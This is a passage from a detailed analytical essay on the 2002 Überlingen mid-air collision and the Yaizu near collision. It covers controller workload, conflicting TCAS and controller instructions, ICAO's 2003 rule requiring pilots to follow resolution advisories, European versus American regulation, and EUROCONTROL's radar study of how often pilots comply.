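| 21:34:56 | Finishes speaking | Captain pushes the column forward; TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58–59 | | Copilot: "It says climb"; instructor: "He is guiding us down" | Captain disconnects the autopilot and starts down |
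| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | Instructor acknowledges at once | |
| 21:35:05 | | Captain steepens the descent | Copilot: "Traffic right there" |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 21:35:13 | Reports traffic to the Tupolev's right, though it is on the left | Instructor asks where it is | |
| 21:35:19 | Does not hear the Boeing's call | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "Increase climb"; copilot: "It says climb!" | |
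| 21:35:30–31 | | Captain pulls back hard | Copilot: "Descend hard"; captain pushes fully forward |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their TCAS display for well over a minute before the first alert. They could see that it was at their own height and probably expected to have to avoid it. The controller's order to descend reached them seven seconds before the RA to climb, so they had already started down when the RA came.

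The crew discussed the copilot's objection for about four seconds, and because they were disagreeing, nobody acknowledged the controller's first order. The controller therefore repeated it more urgently, and the instructor took this as confirmation that they should descend. The TCAS display gave the Boeing's relative height and could mark a climb or descent with an arrow, so the instructor could have seen that the Boeing was descending too. But the display was small, and the BFU thought crews were more likely to miss such details on it than on a larger one. The controller then told the instructor, wrongly, that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet.

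The crews could see each other's lights, but on a dark night with no horizon they could not judge the other aircraft's height or path until it was too late. The Tupolev's navigator thought the Boeing would pass beneath them. In the last seconds the Tupolev's captain pulled up and the Boeing's captain pushed down, which might have saved them. Only the Boeing's tail fin struck the Tupolev, so a few more metres of vertical separation would probably have let the Boeing pass underneath.

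In both accidents, someone behind the front seats had part of the information the pilot in command lacked. The Tupolev's spare copilot twice pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. Late in the investigation, the first officer in a rear seat of the 747's cockpit recalled telling the captain that the DC-10 was descending too. The captain did not remember hearing this. The commission thought a plain suggestion to follow the RA might have changed his mind.

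### Why the Zurich controller acted too late

Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15. Managers had tolerated this unofficial practice for years. The remaining controller, whose assistant was not qualified to control traffic, was doing the work of a planner, a radar controller and, in part, a supervisor. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen, on a different frequency that he could use only from the next desk.

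Technicians were reorganising the airspace sectors in the computer system that night. To do this, they had cut the link between the main radar computer and the controller's screen, so the visual conflict warning did not work. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had developed a fault. Neither the written notices nor the spoken briefing explained that the controller would lose the visual warning. An audible warning still worked and sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it.

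The controller gave much of his attention to the Airbus. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen about it but could not get through. Meanwhile, controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger to the other two aircraft. Their system raised an alarm at 21:33:24, and they started ringing Zurich 12 seconds later, but all 11 attempts failed.

According to the BFU, the controller had until 21:33:49 to order the Tupolev to descend and still keep the required 1,000 feet between the aircraft. He gave the order exactly a minute late. If Karlsruhe's first call had connected, it would have reached him 13 seconds before the deadline.

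When the controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem. The Airbus was calling again, so he went back to the other desk. The Boeing's crew reported their descent as soon as the frequency was free, 23 seconds after their RA, and he missed the call. His radar could not have alerted him much earlier. It updated every 12 seconds, and at 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing 100 feet below its assigned height, within the normal tolerance. The next update, eight seconds before the collision, was the first to show clearly that the Boeing was descending.

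In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, written for EUROCONTROL, Johnson (2004) argued that the investigation had paid too little attention to how the technical work was planned. The German investigators recommended better information about maintenance and a backup telephone system, but listed neither problem as a cause. They also offered little guidance on how to assess the risk of removing so many aids at once. Johnson also found that the Swiss organisations had missed the chance to learn from two earlier near misses with similarities to the accident.

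This criticism matters for the TCAS rule because an RA often means that something has already gone wrong on the ground. The controller who might then overrule TCAS may be the one who missed the conflict, and whatever caused the miss may also make a good late decision less likely.

### Contradictory manuals and rules

The Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller had some support in their flight manual. It described looking out and following all the controller's instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Its table of procedures listed the response to an RA as a recommendation. But the manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA. The controller ordered a descent and TCAS ordered a climb, so the crew could not comply with both passages.

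The TCAS manufacturer's guide had a similar contradiction. It called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller had priority, but also required pilots to follow an RA without delay when it conflicted with a clearance.

ICAO's procedures described TCAS as an aid to pilots and left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. ICAO clearly warned against flying opposite to a resolution advisory (RA), but the warning was in an attachment to a volume of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures did not cover what to do when an RA and a contrary order from a controller arrived together.

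In October 1998 the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had already advised pilots who received conflicting instructions to follow the RA, and British guidance was the same. The European advice did not legally bind either aircraft's operator, one Russian and the other based in Bahrain. However, the Boeing's operator had based its training on American guidance, and its manual ruled out manoeuvring against an RA.

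The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised RAs in a simulator, the captain as recently as the week before. The Tupolev's operator had no simulator with TCAS, so its crews learned in a classroom and in the cockpit of an aircraft on the ground. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and according to the airline, none of these pilots had ever experienced a TCAS alert in service.

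Russia's right-of-way rule may also have made a descent seem natural to the Tupolev's crew. When two aircraft converged at the same height, the pilot who saw the other on the left had to descend, and the pilot who saw it on the right had to climb. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so the rule agreed with the controller's order to descend. However, German rules applied in that airspace, and the BFU thought that right of way had no practical significance in the accident.

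The crew could therefore reasonably think that the controller's order took priority, although the ban on contrary manoeuvres should have made them hesitate. A regulator could not fairly blame them for choosing wrongly between instructions that regulators and manufacturers had failed to reconcile.

### The official causes, and what TCAS would have achieved

The BFU found two immediate causes. The controller did not notice the conflict in time, and gave his order when he could no longer ensure the required separation. The Tupolev's crew followed that order and kept following it against their RA.

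The investigation also identified systemic causes. The rules and instructions for TCAS, from ICAO's documents down to the operators' manuals, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Managers at the Swiss control company did not ensure that controllers staffed every open workstation through the night, and for years they had tolerated one controller working alone.

On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow RAs even when a controller gave conflicting instructions. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003, after receiving recommendations from two national investigations but before the final report on the collision appeared in May 2004.

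EUROCONTROL specialists ran three simulations of the encounter for the investigators, using different sources of data. They confirmed that TCAS had issued its alerts as designed and found that the first RAs would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The aircraft had started only about 50 feet apart in height, with the Boeing slightly lower, and TCAS had used that difference to select which one should descend.

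This is strong evidence about one encounter, because the simulations started from the recorded positions of the real aircraft rather than from a statistical model. The Boeing's captain disconnected the autopilot within about two seconds, which also showed that a pilot could respond in time. But the finding compares the actual outcome only with what would have happened if both crews had fully obeyed TCAS, not with what would have happened if both had obeyed the controller.

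### Obeying the controller would also have worked

The BFU found that the Boeing was level at 36,000 feet until its crew responded to their RA, and that the Tupolev, which was following the controller's instruction, was at 34,890 feet when the two aircraft collided. The controller had not told the Boeing's crew to change height. If they had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath them, slightly more than the separation the controller was supposed to maintain.

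The first order off Yaizu would have worked in the same way, even though the trainee gave it to the wrong aircraft. Six seconds before the two aircraft crossed, the 747 was at about 36,300 feet. If the DC-10 had stayed at 37,000 feet, it would have passed at least 700 feet above it.

Each accident shows that it is dangerous for one crew to obey the controller while the other obeys TCAS, but neither shows by itself whether both crews should obey the controller or TCAS. A rule always to follow the controller would have made it clear to the Tupolev's instructor what to do, and would have ended the argument in his cockpit as quickly as a rule always to follow TCAS.

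Two accidents can't show how often controllers or TCAS are wrong either. Investigators examined these cases because they went badly, and a controller's late order that worked would rarely lead to such a report. To compare error rates, we would need to know how often TCAS and controllers give opposite orders, and how often each order would have been safe. Both controllers were also working under unusual difficulty. One was in training, and the other was alone with much of his equipment out of service. Better staffing and radar software might have prevented both conflicts without any change to the pilots' rule.

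The Zurich radar updated every 12 seconds, and in Japan, according to the commission, the positions and heights on controllers' screens were between 2 and 13 seconds old. These delays were normal for the equipment, so they would have put controllers at a disadvantage to TCAS in many other encounters too.

A rule that puts the controller first could be written in two ways, and each has a serious drawback. The stricter version would require crews to stay on their clearance whatever TCAS ordered. But at Überlingen, their clearances had put both aircraft at the same height. The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision. If the Airbus had occupied him for another minute, this rule would have required both crews to fly on at 36,000 feet, about 50 feet apart vertically.

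TCAS would then be little more than a warning to look out and call the controller. Airlines would lose most of its benefit when they need it most, when the controller has missed or caused a conflict. Much of the risk reduction that Arino and colleagues estimated for Europe depends on pilots being free to deviate from their clearances.

In both accidents, the crews acted as they would have under a milder rule that let them follow RAs unless the controller gave them a new order during the encounter. Controllers gave the Tupolev and the 747 new orders to descend, and their crews obeyed. The Boeing and the DC-10 received no such order, so their crews followed TCAS and descended too.

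For the milder rule to work, the controller would have to give both aircraft compatible orders by voice in the half-minute or so that remains after an RA. The Zurich controller took nearly eight seconds to give his first order to one aircraft. Off Yaizu, the controllers gave five orders in 38 seconds. The first used the wrong flight number, the fourth addressed a flight that was not there, and the fifth reversed the first. The controllers were sharing one radio channel with crews who were already busy, and most of their orders got no answer.

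The two accidents show that regulators needed to choose a single rule, but the case for putting TCAS first therefore depends more on how the alternatives would work in general. TCAS can respond to a conflict that the controller has not noticed, and it can give both crews compatible orders almost at once. That speed, together with the simulations, is why regulators were right to choose TCAS.

ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) still gives pilots the same main lesson, "follow the RA". The BFU accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". That was true at Überlingen, where neither crew could judge the other's height by eye in the dark. Off Yaizu it was true until the last few seconds, when the DC-10's pilots saw in daylight that the 747 was about to hit them and pulled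 up against their RA.

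## The rule to obey TCAS and the discretion it left

ICAO first advised pilots to follow TCAS rather than a controller in August 1997, nearly five years before Überlingen. In 2003 it made that advice an instruction and put it in the document on pilots' operating procedures. It also kept a sentence reserving the pilot's full authority, so the new rule still left pilots some discretion.

### What authorities already advised

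ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to member states, reprints the 1997 advice as one item in a long list of training objectives. A pilot who received conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS "should follow the RA". A crew that decided not to follow an RA should at least not change its vertical speed in the opposite direction. ICAO also wanted each airline to specify, in line with its regulator's advice, when crews need not follow an RA, rather than leave this to the crew's discretion.

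So ICAO already intended to move part of the decision from the cockpit to the airline and its regulator. But it addressed the advice to people who design training, used the word "should", and did not change its operating procedures. The BFU thought the 1997 text was much clearer than those procedures and partly contradicted them.

In a circular of October 2001, the FAA told crews to respond to an RA immediately, and not to manoeuvre against one solely because a controller had ordered it. But a crew could disregard an RA if it had definitely seen the other aircraft and could keep clear of it. The TCAS Transition Program (2002) sent this guidance to American operators again that August, after several poor responses by pilots had left aircraft closer together than TCAS was designed to keep them. Germany had given similar advice in November 2000. Pilots there could choose not to follow an RA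 if they saw the traffic and judged that they did not need to change their path, but they should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA.

Some of this agreement may come from one person. In a forum post, *TCAS/ACAS Origins and Guidance Material*, someone who claims to be the main author of an earlier British guide says they put much the same sentence into the European guidance of 1998 and into ICAO's. The European sentence is identical to ICAO's of 1997, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't confirm it. If the claim is true, the documents are weaker evidence of independent expert opinion than their number suggests.

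### From advice to rule, 2002 to 2004

Two calls for change in July 2002 did not result from Überlingen: EUROCONTROL's bulletin and the Japanese commission's recommendations.

On 30 August 2002 ICAO wrote to its member states, urgently asking them to have national documents and airline manuals stress the importance of following an RA even if a controller ordered something else. It also asked states to make airlines train their crews in this and test them during regular proficiency checks. ICAO changed no rule in the letter. It gave the Japanese report as its reason for writing and noted only that an investigation was under way in Germany. Its Air Navigation Commission, a technical body, was to consider the Japanese recommendations in a session beginning on 7 October.

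The BFU sent ICAO its own recommendation on 1 October, six days before that session. It said pilots should be required to obey an RA even if a controller gave a contrary order before the RA (as at Überlingen), during it or after it. In November, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) called for training to clarify the responsibilities of pilots and controllers during an RA.

After the session, ICAO sent its members draft amendments, which they widely supported. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), a paper by ICAO's secretariat, reports that the ICAO Council adopted a change to Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft, on 13 March 2003. The change took effect on 27 November and required airlines' operations manuals to include policy, instructions, procedures and training requirements for avoiding collisions and using TCAS.

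The instruction to follow an RA is in ICAO's operating procedures, known as PANS-OPS, not in the amendment to Annex 6. The Council also amended PANS-OPS for use in 2003. The Annex 6 text is a Standard, and a state that departs from a Standard must notify ICAO. PANS-OPS has a lower legal status, and its force depends more on national law and airline manuals. The BFU had also asked ICAO to amend Annex 2, the rules of the air, but the secretariat's paper lists no such change.

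ICAO's paper presents the amendments as a response to the Japanese recommendations, so the rule had causes besides Überlingen. The advice was already five years old, and Japan's investigation would have put the question before ICAO even without the collision. But neither the August letter nor the 2003 paper mentions a draft of binding wording from before July 2002. The collision probably sped up the change, and may have helped it win wide support.

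The BFU published its final report in May 2004, after the main change had been made, but still asked ICAO to make its documents consistent and to check compliance through its audits. It also asked the FAA to have the TCAS manufacturer rewrite its manual, and Russia to train crews with simulators or interactive computer programs.

### What the new wording requires

ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* contains the amended text, and the BFU's report quotes the version in force at the time of the collision.

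| Subject | July 2002 | Amended text, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of TCAS indications | To assist pilots | Pilots must use them to avoid potential collisions |
| Following an RA | No explicit instruction | Immediately, unless it would endanger the aircraft |
| Conflict with a controller's order | Not covered | Follow the RA |
| Manoeuvring in the opposite sense | Not covered | Prohibited |
| Size of the deviation | The minimum necessary | The minimum necessary |
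| Pilot's "best judgement and full authority" | Preserved | Preserved, and extended to averting a potential collision |

Pilots must "respond immediately by following the RA as indicated". This leaves no time to consult the controller or debate the RA in the cockpit, as the Tupolev's crew did. Pilots must also follow the indicated vertical speed, not just the direction. The FAA had warned that an excessive response could interfere with other traffic and set off further RAs.

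Under the next clause, pilots must follow the RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre. ICAO did not use the BFU's phrase about orders given before, during or after the RA, but it set no limit on timing. European airline rules were more specific, requiring crews to follow an RA even if it conflicted with the "vertical element" of a controller's instruction. A crew told to turn and descend can therefore still make the turn while following an RA to climb.

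Pilots must also not manoeuvre in the opposite sense to an RA. However, a crew already descending when it receives an RA to climb could argue that continuing to descend is not a manoeuvre. ICAO dealt with this in a note, which warns that a "lack of manoeuvres" can also cause a collision if the aircraft keeps moving the wrong way. The BFU wanted that point in the rule itself. Its 2004 recommendation would have prohibited pilots from maintaining a vertical speed in the opposite sense to an RA, which is what the Tupolev's crew did after receiving theirs.

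The remaining clauses limit how long the crew departs from the controller's plan. The crew must obey any change to the RA, tell the controller as soon as workload permits, and return promptly to the clearance once the conflict is over.

### The exceptions

A pilot need not follow an RA if doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. ICAO does not define this danger, but a note gives stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings precedence over TCAS. In each case, following the RA could cause a crash.

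The equipment applies part of this order of precedence automatically. According to ICAO's training objectives, TCAS stops its spoken RAs and gives only traffic advisories while a windshear or ground-proximity warning is active. The objectives don't mention a similar change for a stall warning, so the crew may have to apply the order themselves in that case.

ICAO allowed crews not to follow an RA when following it would be dangerous, but did not repeat this exception in its ban on manoeuvring in the opposite direction. A crew that can't climb safely may therefore stay level but may not descend. This agrees with EUROCONTROL's advice to crews who receive a climb RA at their maximum altitude.

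The sentence that preserves the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" is much broader. The BFU criticised the 2002 version for giving pilots a freedom incompatible with how TCAS works. ICAO kept the sentence, added the words about averting a potential collision, and applied it to all TCAS procedures, including the ban on opposite manoeuvres.

Taken literally, this wording could undo the rule, because any pilot who disobeys an RA could cite it. It makes more sense as a reserve power for emergencies the drafters did not foresee. An absolute ban on departing from an RA would have made the DC-10 pilots' last-moment pull-up off Yaizu a breach. ICAO therefore had good reason to keep some discretion, but it could have limited it to cases of immediate and obvious danger.

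### What controllers must do, and what they can see

In July 2002, ICAO's procedures for air traffic control already prohibited a controller from trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported an RA. No international rule yet required pilots to follow an RA, so a crew could choose the controller's order instead. The 2003 amendments made following the RA a duty for pilots.

Under the current wording, given in *ACAS Regulation and Procedures* (2026) on the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the controller must wait until the crew reports "Clear of Conflict". Responsibility for separation returns when the controller acknowledges that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, or when the crew accepts a new one. This gap in responsibility matters when a third aircraft is nearby, because TCAS can order a manoeuvre towards an aircraft that it does not yet class as a threat.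 It will change the RA only if that aircraft becomes one.

ICAO also tried to stop air traffic services from relying on TCAS. Controllers had to separate aircraft with TCAS just as they would aircraft without it, and a state could not take TCAS into account when deciding whether an area needed air traffic services. Without these rules, TCAS might have become a reason to weaken the safeguards for which it was meant to be a last resort.

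American investigators took the same view after Überlingen. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2003), the NTSB asked the FAA to add conflict alerts to backup radar systems, and noted that these alerts should not interfere with crews' response to TCAS. It cited an incident from April 2000, in which a Boeing 747 and a Boeing 757 came too close at 39,000 feet over Nebraska. The controller was handling about 17 aircraft on a backup system without conflict alerts, and learned of the problem when the 747's pilot reported climbing in response to TCAS. Unlike in the two accidents, the controller had given no order to compare with the TCAS instruction. This case instead supports giving TCAS priority because the system detected a conflict the controller had missed.

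The controller's duty not to intervene begins when the pilot reports a TCAS advisory, which may be late. SKYbrary's *ACAS* page tells controllers to expect this delay, since crews fly the aircraft first and talk afterwards. Until the report arrives, a controller can unknowingly contradict TCAS without breaking any rule.

An aircraft could instead send its RAs to the controller's screen automatically, which is called downlink. ICAO listed it for further study in April 2003. A year later the BFU recommended developing it with either Mode S radar, which can collect extra data from transponders, or the position and other data that aircraft broadcast.

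Downlink might have helped at Überlingen, but it would have given the controller little time to react. The Zurich radar updated every 12 seconds and would have done so at about 21:35:00, four seconds after the RAs. The controller repeated his order to descend at 21:35:03. If the radar had carried the RAs without further delay, he would have had about three seconds to notice them and decide not to repeat the order. If the radar had updated a few seconds later, he would have repeated the order before he could see them.

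More than twenty years later, some countries show RAs to controllers and others do not. Better equipment would not settle the legal question of when a controller must stop intervening. The wording that SKYbrary quotes still ties the ban to the pilot's report, so it does not expressly cover a controller who sees an RA on the screen before the crew reports it. ICAO could extend the ban to that case, but a displayed RA shows what TCAS has ordered, and the crew may not be obeying it. A controller who stopped giving instructions too early could leave such a crew without help from either TCAS or air traffic control.

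### Binding in Europe, advisory in America

In the European Union, pilots have a direct legal duty to follow an RA. The rule, SERA.11014, repeats ICAO's main clauses and uses "shall". SKYbrary's *Regulation 2016/1185 amending Regulation 923/2012 as regards the update of SERA* summarises the amendment that added it to the EU's rules of the air. EASA's *Implementing Rules (IRs) (Commission regulations)* gives 12 October 2017 as the date the rule began to apply. An earlier EU regulation already contained operating rules for RAs, so European pilots were not free to choose before then. Airlines must also establish procedures that ensure their crews comply, according to SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*.

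The British version of SERA.11014, which the UK CAA publishes, also forbids crews from avoiding the duty by switching RAs off. They must fly with RAs enabled unless the aircraft's approved list of permissible equipment faults, an abnormal procedure or limited aircraft performance requires otherwise.

Even so, the EU regulation on collision-avoidance equipment, in the version that EUR-Lex (2025) publishes, still defines an RA as an indication "recommending a manoeuvre". In 2004, the BFU criticised German law for using the same term because it suggests that the pilot has a choice. The definition doesn't cancel the duty to follow an RA, but a pilot who reads only the equipment regulation could think that doing so is optional.

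American regulations permit a pilot to deviate from a clearance to follow an RA, but do not require it. The FAA's manual for pilots, which Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded* reproduces, says pilots "should" follow the RA, and keeps the exception for a crew that has definitely seen the other aircraft. A pilot who deviates from a clearance must tell the controller. The FAA's current circular, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), describes itself as an acceptable means of compliance "but not the only means". An airline can still require more of its own crews.

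If a European crew and an American crew each ignored the same RA because they were sure they could see the traffic, only the European crew would therefore have broken a specific rule. EASA has tried to remove the American exception from aircraft manuals used in Europe. Its safety bulletin *SIB 2013-11R1* recommended that manufacturers give no credit to visual contact that contradicts an RA, and asked them to report manuals that did.

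The evidence supports the European rule better than the American exception. The exception depends on the crew being certain it has the right aircraft in sight, and the FAA's own guidance lists reasons why the crew could be mistaken. The case for an exception is more reasonable near airports. ICAO's training objectives warned crews to expect RAs during simultaneous operations on runways less than 1,200 feet apart, where pilots routinely fly close to traffic they can see. That would justify an exception for such approaches, but the American one isn't limited to them.

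### Responsibility and liability

Pilots' representatives did not always want more discretion, which can also expose pilots to blame for their choices. FlightGlobal's *IFALPA sparks row over use of TCAS in RVSM airspace* reports that IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, accused the UK CAA of issuing guidelines that in effect encouraged pilots to disregard RAs.

The FAA acknowledged that pilots might hesitate to leave a clearance because they feared its scrutiny afterwards, but it also told them that a crew that did not respond to an RA "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". The Flight Safety Foundation quotes similar wording from a later FAA circular. A firm duty to follow RAs relieves much of this worry, since pilots can cite the rule when they obey and have to show that obeying was dangerous only if they refuse.

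A pilot in command who obeys TCAS is still responsible for averting a collision under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, as was already the case under ICAO's right-of-way rule in 2002. The FAA likewise tells pilots that TCAS does not "alter or diminish" their basic authority and responsibility. Its reason is that TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so pilots must still look out for other aircraft.

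This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a commander cannot be responsible for a flight while having to obey a machine. The commander remains responsible for everything TCAS can't detect, and for recognising when an RA is dangerous to follow. The answer is less satisfactory when a crew correctly follows a mistaken RA and people are hurt. ICAO's 2003 procedures give that crew no immunity and do not specify whether the airline, the manufacturer or the state should pay.

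Russia raised a different objection in a statement that the BFU published with the appendices to its report, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have followed their RA to climb, because they were at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above them at 36,000. The timing only partly supports this. The controller gave that information 17 seconds after the RA, and when the RA came, the Tupolev was still at about 36,000 feet. According to FlightGlobal's summary, EUROCONTROL advised pilots after the collision to follow the RA even if the controller's traffic information seems to conflict with it.

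Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, because they were on the same frequency and heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. Staying level would have saved both aircraft, but the crew would have had to work out from a call sign that the order was for the aircraft approaching them, and then disregard their own RA within seconds. Under the 2003 wording, a crew in that position must descend unless its commander uses the discretion the rule reserves.

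## How often pilots obey, and what changes when the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

The rule to follow a resolution advisory (RA) protects people only when pilots obey it. The largest public study of their behaviour, from EUROCONTROL, became known for finding that crews followed just 38% of RAs. A fairer scoring method raises that to 55%, and most of the other crews manoeuvred in the right direction but too weakly. Airbus has made its autopilots able to fly the RA. Simulations suggest that this could prevent many more collisions, provided that pilots who now ignore RAs leave the autopilot on.

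### A year of radar data

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used 12 months of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. They compared the RAs that transponders reported to ground radar with each aircraft's vertical speed over the following seconds.

The analysis covered 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least eight seconds, since a pilot may not have time to respond to a shorter one. It excluded 144 of these because they only required the crew to avoid certain vertical speeds and the radar messages did not include the limits, which left 1,032 RAs to score.

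Radar covers every crew in the area, including those whose airlines keep flight recordings private, and no pilot can opt out. But it shows only how the aircraft moved. A crew that saw the other aircraft and chose to disobey looks the same as one that was confused or could not climb. The data are also coarse, because the radar system updated every four seconds and its software smoothed the vertical speeds to suit controllers' displays.

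### Why the same study gives 38% and 55%

Under the strict scoring method, which follows guidance from IATA and EUROCONTROL, an RA counts as followed if the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds later is within 300 feet per minute of the one TCAS ordered. By this measure, crews followed 391 of the 1,032 RAs, or 38%. The response was too weak in 24% of cases and excessive in 4%. In the remaining 34%, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the order.

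That last figure caused the most concern. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, repeated it and called the trend alarming.

The strict method doesn't account for what the aircraft was doing when the RA arrived. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off. A pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes will start after five seconds, then slow the climb by about 480 feet per minute each second. At the eight-second check the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so the pilot fails the test despite responding correctly. Most of the supposed opposite responses to level-off orders turned out, on examination, to be late or gradual responses by crews who had been climbing fast.

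The lenient method calculates how far a pilot could have changed the vertical speed in the time available, and asks for no more than that. It gives these results at eight seconds:

- 55% of crews followed the RA.
- 31% responded in the right direction, but too weakly.
- 9% made no measurable response.
- 4% responded excessively.
- 1% changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction.

The study's total for this method covers only 894 RAs. Its count of level-off orders matches the number that lasted at least 16 seconds, so the total appears to omit shorter ones. Adding these from the study's other tables gives 561 out of 1,029, which is also 55%.

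The lenient figure is the better estimate of compliance, because a crew that passes that test has done what the equipment's calculation requires. The strict test is a little less harsh than it looks, because radar delays could put the eight-second check as late as 11 seconds after the RA, as Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) explained in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, a magazine article on the first edition.

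The reported figure also depends on the edition. The first, from October 2020, used only the strict method, and its result of 38% reached the press and the pilots' federations. After comments from experts, the researchers corrected their data and added the lenient method in 2021. The corrections raised the total number of RAs of all kinds from 1,373 to 1,503, but the strict result remained 38%. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* quotes 58.7% from the April 2021 edition, which is close to the latest edition's lenient result of 59% for airline crews alone.

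EUROCONTROL's figures are still the main public measure of compliance. SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, last updated in March 2025, summarises the results of both methods. SKYbrary also offers airlines a *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, which uses only the lenient method because that method is "more sophisticated and nuanced". IATA planned to add indicators based on the same method to its data-sharing programme for airlines in 2025. These could eventually provide better figures, since aircraft record their own movements far more precisely than radar does.

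### Crews flew climbs and descents worst

Compliance depended heavily on the type of order. The 12- and 16-second columns below include only RAs that lasted that long.

| Order | First RAs | Strict, 8 s | Strict, 12 s | Strict, 16 s | Lenient, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 21% | 14% | 30% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 31% | 23% | 34% |
| Level off, upward sense (usually from a descent) | 353 | 42% | 68% | 70% | 65% |
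| Level off, downward sense (usually from a climb) | 406 | 44% | 58% | 58% | 61% |

Level-off orders, which typically go to aircraft approaching their assigned level fast, made up about two-thirds of all RAs. Measured compliance with these orders rose considerably when pilots were allowed more time to respond. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that some pilots delay their response until they reach the level the controller assigned. That would explain the increase, but it would also mean those pilots were following their clearance rather than TCAS.

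Extra time improved compliance with climb and descent orders only slightly. After 16 seconds, crews were correctly flying only 6 of the 42 climb orders still in force, although in another 7 cases they were climbing faster than ordered. Climb and descent orders matter more than most level-off orders because they require the crew to do something it had not planned.

The clearest examples are aircraft that were flying level when TCAS told them to climb or descend, though there were only 38 of them. By the lenient test, two crews followed the order at eight seconds, 11 responded weakly, one moved the wrong way and 24 did not measurably respond. Vertical speeds on radar lag behind the aircraft's movements, so some of these crews had probably just begun to respond, but it is hard to attribute the whole result to the equipment.

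Neither method is good at counting the behaviour that caused the collision over Überlingen, where one crew kept moving against its RA. The strict method includes crews who were still correcting their flight path. The lenient method counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction, so it would record a crew that kept descending steadily against a climb order as "no response".

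Combining the tables for climb and descend orders gives a rough range. By the strict method, 33 of 270 crews (12%) were moving in the opposite direction after eight seconds. By the lenient method, the count was 18 (7%), made up of nine crews that changed speed in the wrong direction and nine that were already moving the wrong way and did not measurably respond. So perhaps one climb or descend order in ten met with the kind of response that defeats coordination. This is far below 34%, but too high for a rule that leaves so little room for error.

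TCAS sometimes issues a second RA because the first is not working. But more than four-fifths of the 169 second RAs in the study only instructed crews to ease off, and pilots often eased off less than instructed. When TCAS strengthened or reversed an order, crews responded too weakly or in the wrong direction more than half the time. The study recorded only five true reversals, and crews flew two of them correctly. The benefit of version 7.1's better reversal rule depends on pilots responding to such a sudden change of order, and five cases are far too few to measure how often they do.

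Airline crews complied most often, at 59% by the lenient test, compared with 51% for cargo operators, 41% for military and miscellaneous flights and 40% for business jets. The cargo and military groups were small. Compliance differed little between aircraft registered in EASA member states and those registered elsewhere. All these flights were in European airspace, so that comparison can't show whether the stricter European rule works better than the American one.

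Some aircraft could not give their crews an RA. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, TCAS was not operating on 1.4%. Another 0.6% flew for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. The researchers thought most of these crews had selected that mode by mistake. The mistake is easy to miss because the cockpit display still shows the surrounding traffic.

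The study has no comparable figures from before 2003, so it can't show whether the duty to obey improved compliance. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study in which roughly 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alerts. Differences in scoring could easily account for the gap between the two studies, so it does not mean pilots have since become worse.

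### What happened when crews did not comply

The researchers also looked at how far apart the aircraft were vertically when they passed. They selected encounters in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and in which the crew received only one RA. These are the averages by the strict method:

| Order | Followed | Too weak | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
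| Climb | 643 ft (1 case) | 331 ft (11) | 268 ft (8) |
| Descend | 407 ft (4) | 295 ft (12) | 60 ft (2) |
| Level off, upward sense | 688 ft (17) | 565 ft (3) | 637 ft (13) |
| Level off, downward sense | 615 ft (6) | 836 ft (3) | 872 ft (7) |

For climb and descend orders, average separation was greatest when crews obeyed and smallest when they moved the wrong way, as the theory predicts. But only five of the 38 crews obeyed, so a few more cases could easily change the averages. The sample also excluded aircraft that passed more than 1,000 feet apart, including those that did so because the crew obeyed.

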